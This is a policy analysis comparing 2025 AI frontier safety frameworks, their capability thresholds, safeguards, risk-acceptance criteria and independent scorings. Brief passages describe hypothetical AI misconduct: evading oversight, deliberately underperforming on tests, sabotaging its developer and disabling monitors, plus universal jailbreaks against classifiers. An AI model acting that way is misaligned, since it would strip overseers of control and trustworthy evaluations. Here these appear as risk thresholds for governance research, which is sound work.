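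Researchers have begun to collect estimates for harms that people can describe. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

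The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. These safeguards would remove most of the added risk, but an AI developer controls only some of them. If it relied on the screening law to stay within its limit, its acceptance criterion would depend on legislators.

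These answers are averages of opinion about an event with almost no precedent, and the same experts were badly wrong about timing. They judged that AI matching the virologists would multiply the risk by five, but most of them expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A company that relied on their forecasts to decide when to prepare stronger safeguards would have been years late.

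The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with the results of Active Site's randomised trial of how much language models improve people's skills in a biology laboratory. Generalist forecasters with strong track records predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved noticeably closer together. They also expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double, so a company shouldn't assume that risk rises in proportion to test scores.

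Forecasters who agree may still be wrong about epidemics, but the trial gave them evidence to learn from, and similar experiments could gradually narrow the range of plausible estimates. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate towards the company's preferred answer.

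An estimate can be useful without being precise. Campos suggests giving a range, such as 1 to 10%, for the chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Suppose the company in the worked example knew only that there were between 10 and 1,000 attempts a year. With the strongest safeguards, the model would add between 0.002 and 0.2 successes, so the company could not tell whether it was within its limit. It could still work out that safeguards blocking 98.75% of the help would keep it within the limit even with 1,000 attempts. A wide range would then lead to stricter safeguards, whereas a company whose framework has no estimate can ignore its uncertainty.

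### Different methods for different risks

By mid-2025 some participants had moved towards a compromise that differs from the industry's. Campos and Schuett, who had each co-written one of the main papers, both contributed to a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford. The memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), recommends that companies define tiers of risk numerically wherever the evidence allows, by harmful scenarios where the margin of error is unacceptably large, and by capabilities only if scenarios don't work either. The Code, published the following month, instead requires tiers defined by capability for its four specified risks.

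Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the best candidate for quantification. Organisations already record many incidents, which gives analysts a baseline, and minor attacks using AI will probably come before major ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a similar view and proposes Bayesian networks, which break a threat into linked factors and assign probabilities to them. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely in severity.

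Anterola and colleagues tested this in July 2026. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They then calculated how much harm a model might add if it could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, developers would have to reduce the model's exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative, but they could specify what an auditor should measure, including how often identity checks let the wrong people through and how often attackers evade monitoring.

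The evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a defensible figure, so the argument for capability thresholds as a temporary proxy is still strong for biological weapons but much weaker for cyberattacks. Even for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold as the minimum trigger for stronger safeguards, which a model crosses when it completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They justify this threshold by the change in what models can do, so it would stand even if their estimates of harm proved wrong.

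Older industries also combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found this in all five fields they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Engineers rule out certain events by design and estimate the likelihood of the rest. The paper treats capability scores only as inputs to such an estimate. Touzet and colleagues doubt that AI developers can yet rule out events by design, because nobody designs the inner workings of a large model part by part, as engineers do with a reactor. A developer can require that its model never help anyone build a weapon, but it can only check this by testing the model.

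## 2025: the three frameworks revised while the Code was written and signed

All three companies revised their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February, Anthropic amended its policy on 31 March and 14 May, and OpenAI replaced its beta framework on 15 April. The final Code appeared on 10 July, and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September. Between May and August, each company also released a model that it could not confidently place below its own threshold for biological weapons.

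### Google DeepMind matches security to its CCLs

In its first framework, Google DeepMind described levels of safeguards without assigning any of them to a CCL. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, using RAND's five-level scale.

| Field | What a model at the CCL could do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Substantially increase the ability of an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties | 2 |
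| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | 2 |
| Cyber uplift | Cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | 2 |
| AI research uplift | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | 3 |
| AI research autonomy | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | 4 |

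The company also explained why it stopped at these levels, and its reasons amount to a first justification for accepting some residual risk. On CBRN weapons, it argued that a stolen model could do great damage, but that actors with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal one. This assumes that more capable thieves would not sell or publish the weights. On cyberattacks, it expected that defences might improve along with the models, which it treated as a reason against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation.

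Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the whole field and said they would be of limited use unless every developer adopted them. It could lower the levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not contributed to severe harm, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks.

For deployment, a standard process replaced the four levels of safeguards in version 1.0. Staff would develop safeguards and a safety case, and a corporate governance body would decide whether the case was adequate before general release. This gave the company a decision procedure but dropped the earlier idea of keeping incidents below a number set in advance, the closest the company had come to a limit on residual risk.

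Version 2.0 also covered deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It added two CCLs for this risk. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out such behaviour without extra safeguards. The company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second CCL, monitoring would no longer be enough, and the company did not yet have a safeguard.

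The company dropped its CCL for helping experts create new biological threats, which left a single CCL for CBRN weapons. If a model reached that CCL, the framework would have no higher tier, although the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

### OpenAI keeps only High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. OpenAI removed Low and Medium because it had not used them. High now means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means that it opens a route without precedent. Severe harm now means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, instead of "many individuals", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic criterion is unchanged.

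| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
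| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible using 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and moved it to other company policies. Nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to survive and copy itself became research categories, which OpenAI would study without setting High or Critical thresholds. Its tiers therefore covered less of the Code's list of specified risks than in 2023, when the framework included persuasion, all CBRN threats and model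 autonomy.

If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025, so the rule would have stopped that model's development altogether.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI can release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This test replaced the post-mitigation score in the 2023 framework. OpenAI now saw rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards as a flawed approach, explaining that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

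The new method starts with the ways in which a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each one, OpenAI identifies safeguards, a method of measuring how well they work, and an "efficacy threshold" that they should meet. A safeguard against malicious users can support one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
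- **Usage monitoring:** people or automated systems catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

The third claim corrects a weakness of the 2023 framework, in which restricting a model to trusted users could not change its score. OpenAI lists separate claims for a model that might act against its operators, for example that the model cannot cause the harm on its own or that reliable oversight would stop it.

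OpenAI collects the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This is a better way of assessing safeguards than rerunning capability tests, but a weaker acceptance criterion as written. Under the earlier criterion, an outsider could at least recognise the difference between Medium and High. OpenAI gave no efficacy thresholds and described its examples of safeguards and tests as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague" and points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the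 right requirement at any level of dangerous capability. That requirement restates the aim of an acceptance criterion without defining when a company has achieved it.

OpenAI added something like a safety margin. Its testers use versions of the model that rarely refuse and the best available tools, and OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. If a model appears to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can use a conservative upper estimate instead. The framework does not specify the size of either allowance.

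### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may change its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

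Anthropic's policy has a similar exception, but it does not commit to remaining more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but they set no fixed minimum, so the limit would depend on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of a model's help to attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 50%. Attackers would probably choose the rival's model, so OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and argue that it had added little to the overall risk.

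A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decision even when OpenAI does not invoke this exception. The Safety Advisory Group considers four factors when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and one is the baseline risk from other companies' models. This judgement does not require a public acknowledgement. Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no exception for competitors.

OpenAI promised to start preparing safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, and wrote that its systems would "soon" be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. It gave no dates or probabilities for reaching the High or Critical threshold in any field.

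### Anthropic adds higher thresholds and narrows its security standard

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, effective 31 March, added a second threshold for CBRN weapons, CBRN-4, above the existing one, now called CBRN-3. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The test is whether a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

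Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research. A model that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress (AI R&D-5) required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. Anthropic still had no threshold for cyberattacks or persuasion.

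The new thresholds strengthened the first of the seven elements by giving Anthropic a tier above the one its models were approaching. They did less for the fifth, safeguards for each tier, because Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections but postponed describing them.

In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The objection is partly right, because outsiders did not know what the ASL-4 protections would be, but Anthropic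 had defined the abilities that would call for those protections and so could check a model for them.

Version 2.2, effective 14 May, changed a footnote to widen the group of insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. The standard still covered threats from other employees.

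Anthropic called this revision minor, but the standard no longer requires protection against the people best placed to steal a model. The policy excludes certain outside attackers because the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reason does not apply to an employee who might sell the weights to somebody else. Anthropic promised to keep improving its controls on insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

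### Claude Opus 4 and the rule on uncertainty

Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but since 2024 its policy had been to treat a model as over the threshold when this was uncertain, which provides a safety margin.

The doubt had grown over several months. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, was far enough below CBRN-3 for ASL-2 safeguards, but noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. It decided then to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the evidence that followed:

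- Opus 4 performed clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the CBRN tasks, including tasks on acquiring viruses.
- It behaved more worryingly when experts tried to misuse it, and was better at using tools and carrying out long sequences of work.
- Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and did not come near the threshold. This suggests that Anthropic was responding to test results rather than applying the same precaution to every new model. But the report doesn't give a score at which Anthropic would have judged Opus 4 safe under ASL-2, so outsiders cannot tell how far Opus 4 was from that point.

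Anthropic also had to show that ASL-3 was enough, and it determined that Opus 4 did not require ASL-4. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards across many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that a model would contribute most to CBRN risk by helping repeatedly over a long project, so blocking a single widely available fact mattered less. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

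Before the release, testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for them. The company expected to strengthen the classifiers against new jailbreaks within days to weeks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under that limit would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice a theft.

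Anthropic concluded that these measures met its safeguard standard. It did not estimate the probability that somebody would still use Opus 4 to build a weapon, so it based its decision on that standard and did not separately compare the risk with a limit. It reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold.

### The signatures and two more precautionary decisions

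OpenAI announced on 11 July, the day after the Code's publication, that it intended to sign. Anthropic followed on 21 July and Google on 30 July, three days before the AI Act's duties took effect. In its statement, Anthropic said the Code's mandatory frameworks built on its own policy, and asked for flexibility because companies were still learning how to assess the risks. It cited its latest change to the ASL-3 security standard as an example of learning from practice.

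OpenAI made its own precautionary decision on 17 July. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and complete tasks for a user, as High in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that level. It acknowledged in the system card published with the release that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In early August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning about a problem, had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN uplift CCL. It based this on the model's technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios. Early-warning tests flag a model at the alert threshold, which is lower than the CCL. Google therefore had not found that the model could give a poorly resourced group the help the CCL describes, but it could no longer assume that the model was well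 short of the CCL.

The companies used different kinds of margin. Anthropic's policy made the company responsible for proving that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Google had set a warning threshold that a model would reach before the CCL. OpenAI's framework left the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, based on test results and other evidence. It did not require the company to treat an uncertain case as High. Other managers could have looked at the same evidence and decided to wait.

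None of the three margins had a published size, and all of them concerned uncertainty about what the model could do. The decisions show that companies were willing to add safeguards before they had proof of danger. They are weaker evidence of how much risk the companies accepted once those safeguards were in place.

### METR's model framework

On 13 August METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code and written for an imaginary company. METR warns that the framework may not fully comply with the Code and that its safeguards may be insufficient, but it is useful for comparison because it has a place for each of the seven elements.

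Its cyberattack tier covers models that could carry out damaging attacks on their own, for no more than human experts would cost. METR's test for this is whether the model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company must protect the weights against most malicious attackers before it develops such a model. Before release, it must also verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor use for cybercrime, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

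The CBRN tier turns the three precautionary decisions into a standard. A model reaches the tier if it could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR presumes that this applies to any model that performs about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on relevant tests. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much a model helps people, could overturn the presumption. Before release, the company must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. This specifies how much testing is enough, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework did.

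METR divides loss of control into two tiers of abilities. The first covers a model that can either succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or more than double the speed of researchers' work. The second covers a model able to sabotage its developer, for example by corrupting later models or disabling the systems that monitor it. The developer would have to test its protections against sabotage before using such a model internally.

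METR provides a form for timeline estimates, which a company completes for each risk. The company states the probability that it will develop a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far within a given number of months. It then gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, followed by its justification, assumptions and uncertainties.

In a hypothetical case, a company might estimate a 10% chance that its models will pass the next cyber tier within 4 months, a 50% chance within 10 months and a 90% chance within 24 months. If the security for that tier takes a year to build, the company will more likely than not need it before it is ready. The company would have to start building at once and accept that it may need to pause, or explain why it expects to build the protections faster. A general promise to prepare in time, such as OpenAI's, does not show whether the protections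 are likely to be late.

METR left the figures in the form blank, since only a company could supply them, and did not write the tier for harmful manipulation. For the safety margin, it lists what the company should allow for, such as better results after testing and failing safeguards, but gives no size. For overall risk, it notes that the Code requires a process but prescribes no method, and suggests options that include the yearly limits on particular disasters proposed by Campos and colleagues. Although METR has no product to sell, it too found it easier to write tiers and safeguards than to say how much total risk is acceptable.

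### Google DeepMind writes down its acceptance criteria

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the first of the three companies' frameworks to appear after the final Code. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new version included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The framework describes most CCLs as one important component of its risk acceptance criteria, and its section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria" sorts models into four cases.

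| Finding | When the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|
| No CCL reached | Always, for both development and deployment |
| Misuse CCL reached | If, for example, safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level before external release, and security for the weights is adequate |
| AI research CCL reached | As for misuse, but the safeguards must also be in place before large-scale use inside Google |
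| Misalignment CCL reached | No criteria |

In the first case, the capability threshold alone decides whether Google DeepMind may proceed. The company accepts the risk from a model below every CCL because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

Above a misuse CCL, the decision depends on the safeguards, and the rule is circular. The company must bring the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", and one consideration is whether safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. The other, more concrete considerations are how widely the company will release the model, what comparable models and safeguards are already available, and how often related harm has occurred. The company gives no figure for any of these, and it lists them with the words "for example", so it can accept a risk on other grounds.

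This ordinary test takes competitors' models into account. If a Google model could help a small group build a biological weapon, but another company already sold an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind's criteria would let it count the added risk as low. Anthropic and OpenAI treat a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to change their requirements, and both promise to make a public statement if they do. Google DeepMind could reach a similar result without changing its framework.

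The security condition is equally flexible. A model passes if its weights have the recommended level of protection, if their protection matches that of similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The company describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". Like version 1.0, version 3.0 sets no upper limit on the risk that benefits can outweigh.

Google DeepMind states that its two misalignment levels are exploratory, "intended for illustration only", and carry no explicit acceptance criteria. The framework therefore does not specify whether the developer may continue if a model becomes able to undermine human control. The Code requires tiers and a decision rule for loss of control.

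The AI research CCLs partly fill this gap. Flynn and colleagues explain that a model at these levels might act in undirected ways and would probably be used in the company's own development work, so version 3.0 requires a safety case before large-scale internal use. This protects against some ways of losing control, but it does not cover a deceptive model that is not much help to AI researchers.

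Version 3.0 added an exploratory CCL for harmful manipulation, covering a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also made other definitions harder to measure by dropping the example of doubling the rate of AI progress and the tenfold reduction in the cost of cyberattacks. The cyber CCL now refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to a statement of risk, as the Code's glossary would suggest, but the company did not publish how much harm counts as severe or how it estimates the increase.

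Google DeepMind's safety margin improved. Besides the alert thresholds, its safety case can now account for improvements in the model after testing and the chance that attackers get around the safeguards. The company may lower an alert threshold or test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, but it does not give the buffer's size.

Version 2.0 mentioned putting deployment or further development on hold if available safeguards were insufficient, but version 3.0 omits that sentence. The company still requires an adequate safety case before external release, but the only condition it sets for continuing development above a CCL is security. The Code allows development, as well as release, to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

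### The frameworks at the end of September 2025

The table compares the public texts with the seven elements. Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts predate the final Code.

| Element | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiers | Partly met: two levels each for CBRN weapons and AI research, none for cyberattacks or manipulation | Partly met: two levels in each of three fields, none for manipulation | Partly met: every specified risk covered, two of them only by exploratory CCLs |
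| 2. Decision rule | Partly met: safeguards decide for each threshold, no rule for overall risk | Partly met: "sufficiently minimize", no rule for overall risk | Partly met: written criteria, none for misalignment or overall risk |
| 3. Justification | Partly met: reasons for thresholds and security limits | Partly met: the harm associated with each threshold | Partly met: reasons for CCLs and security levels |
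| 4. Safety margin | Partly met: an uncertain model counts as over the threshold | Partly met: test results count as a lower bound | Partly met: alert thresholds and a buffer of no stated size |
| 5. Safeguards for each tier | Partly met: detailed for ASL-3, missing for ASL-4 | Partly met: required security and sample safeguards for High, none for Critical | Partly met: security levels and a general process for deployment |
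| 6. Timeline estimates | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | Met, with an exception for competitors | Met, with a narrower exception for competitors | Partly met: a firm condition for release, a weaker one for development |

Google DeepMind's written framework improved most, with the number of elements not met falling from three at the end of 2024 to one. OpenAI's gained a partial safety margin, but its decision rule became harder for an outsider to apply. Anthropic's mark for safeguards fell partly because it set new thresholds, adding tiers faster than it described the protections for them.

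The lack of timeline estimates is the clearest gap. Anthropic still made only informal forecasts of test results, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds imply a judgement about how fast its models will improve before the next test. Both companies had some of what they needed to make an estimate. They may also have given the AI Office unpublished estimates.

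## Late 2025: independent reviewers score the frameworks

Two non-profits reviewed the frameworks in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the Code in November, and SaferAI published scores for twelve frameworks in December. Both reviewed the same versions of the three main developers' frameworks (Anthropic's 2.2, OpenAI's second and Google DeepMind's 3.0), but they disagreed on whether Anthropic had defined acceptable risk at all.

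### How SaferAI gave its marks

SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it revised in 2026. SaferAI derived the criteria from the framework of Campos and colleagues, who had adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance.

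Each framework received one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if the company had not mentioned the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A mark of 10% meant the company had only acknowledged the subject, and 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher marked the first three groups of criteria and a second marked governance. Two others then checked the marks for consistency across companies. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks, so that readers could dispute them.

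Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI concludes that companies could already do much better. That conclusion is more convincing for governance, where such a company would score 75% and could learn from banks and nuclear operators. For risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, and SaferAI acknowledges that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

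The overall score is a poor measure of acceptance criteria because setting a risk tolerance counts for less than 9% of it. Anthropic scored 34%, and full marks for its risk tolerance would have raised that to about 42%. Its lead came from governance (49%) and safeguards (41%). It scored 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Low marks for risk tolerance

Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance (a limit on the risk a company accepts), OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%. The table shows five companies' scores on this criterion and on others relevant to the decision to accept risk.

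| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance (combined score) | 7% | 16% | 4% | 22% | 13% |
| Tolerance described at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| Tolerance that includes probabilities | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Capability thresholds described in words | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Reasons why the safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 10% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
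| Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% |

Meta did best because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each field, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not define a risk tolerance for loss of control. Neither company said what probability of such outcomes it would accept. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none showed that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below a stated level.

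The marks are low partly because of how SaferAI built the scale. The definition of the tolerance makes up 80% of this score, divided equally between a description in words, one that includes probabilities and one that is fully numerical. The other 20% depends on how the company set its tolerance, for instance whether it consulted the public or regulators. A company with a perfect description in words, no probabilities and no consultation would score about 27%, so Meta was close to the most it could get without figures. Because the Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, a score of 22% doesn't mean that a company has met only a fifth of what the Code requires.

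Companies were much better at explaining who makes decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release, but the policy doesn't specify how much risk they may approve.

### Reasons for the marks of the three main developers

Anthropic had not defined its "acceptable levels" of risk, so SaferAI treated its capability thresholds as an implied tolerance. It gave that tolerance 25% for the description and nothing for probabilities or consultation. SaferAI scored the thresholds higher when it assessed them as thresholds, but wanted more detail. For example, CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon in one description, and Anthropic did not link it to results on particular tests. Anthropic also did not explain why software tasks of two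 to eight hours were the right checkpoint for AI research.

Anthropic scored 10% for justifying its safeguards, the lowest of the three. SaferAI objected that Anthropic had excluded some insiders from its security standard without using a risk model to show why this was safe. It also objected to the exception that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, because risk tolerance should not depend on what others do. The score is somewhat harsh, since Anthropic did give a reason for excluding certain outside attackers, although that reason relied on tests it had yet to run.

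OpenAI scored 50% for describing its risk tolerance because it defines severe harm and describes what a model at the Critical threshold could lead to, such as a new pathogen that kills millions. SaferAI read these scenarios as risks that OpenAI would not accept, though OpenAI does not label them that way. OpenAI scored 75%, the highest mark for this kind of target, for explaining how robustness, monitoring and restricted access can prevent misuse. It scored only 10% for its security target because it lists the protections that a High model needs without stating what level of protection would be sufficient.

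SaferAI also found a gap in OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI could write the missing Critical standard and resume development before showing that any safeguards met that standard.

Google DeepMind scored 4% for its risk tolerance, even though its framework is the only one of the three with a section on risk acceptance criteria. SaferAI found that the section used undefined phrases such as "severe harm" and an "acceptable level" instead of stating a level of risk, and that it had no criteria at all for misalignment. Google DeepMind also lost marks because version 3.0 made its CCLs less precise and let the company consider competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Version 2.0 already had a similar allowance for security. The company received a small credit, which no other company got, for drawing on research and industry forums when it revises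 its CCLs.

Google DeepMind scored 50% for explaining why its safeguards suit its thresholds, the highest of the twelve companies. Its framework gives a reason for each recommended security level and lists what a safety case could cover, including the chance that attackers get around the safeguards. SaferAI didn't score it higher because the company would write the safety case only after assessing the model. SaferAI wanted the argument made before managers had a finished model they hoped to release. Google DeepMind scored 10% for halting development because its framework makes release conditional on an adequate safety case but does not clearly commit the company to stopping development.

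### The comparison with the Code

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's headings for its comparison but gave no scores. It summarised each relevant measure of the Code and set the companies' policies beside each summary. Three of the eight companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) had no public framework.

The institute reads Anthropic's capability thresholds as a boundary of acceptable risk, but it notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains how it set its thresholds. Google DeepMind refers to "ongoing analysis" of each field but gives no details. On this reading, all three companies had thresholds but had not fully justified them.

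Meta's thresholds were more closely tied to decisions. Meta may release a model at the moderate level, where the model would not give significant help towards a catastrophe. It withholds a model at the high level and stops development at the critical level, where the model could uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario. The critical level is hard to meet because "uniquely" excludes a model that only matches a competitor's.

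xAI had the most specific figures. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and show dishonesty less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. But the Future of Life Institute could not connect either figure to a scenario of harm or to particular safeguards. The institute also found no explicit account of how xAI decides on deployment.

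 xAI argued that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A figure that managers may set aside in this way is not an acceptance criterion, however precise it is.

The institute's summary of Measure 4.1 differs from the Code in ways that affect the comparison. In the summary, companies must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", whereas the Code does not require any tier to mark the limit of acceptable risk. The summary also omits the tier that the model has not yet reached and the judgement about overall risk. It describes the safety margin accurately but briefly.

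Anthropic's thresholds fit the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code better than they fit the full text. They can pass as a boundary of acceptable risk, but Anthropic had no tiers for cyberattacks or manipulation and no rule for overall risk. The summary of Measure 4.2 is also slightly too lenient. The institute writes that companies base their decisions on whether risks are acceptable, while the Code lets them proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

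### Why the verdicts differ

SaferAI found no definition of acceptable risk in the same policy where the Future of Life Institute found a qualitative boundary. They differed mainly because SaferAI wanted companies to state their risk tolerance separately from the thresholds they use to measure risk, while the institute accepted a single threshold for both purposes.

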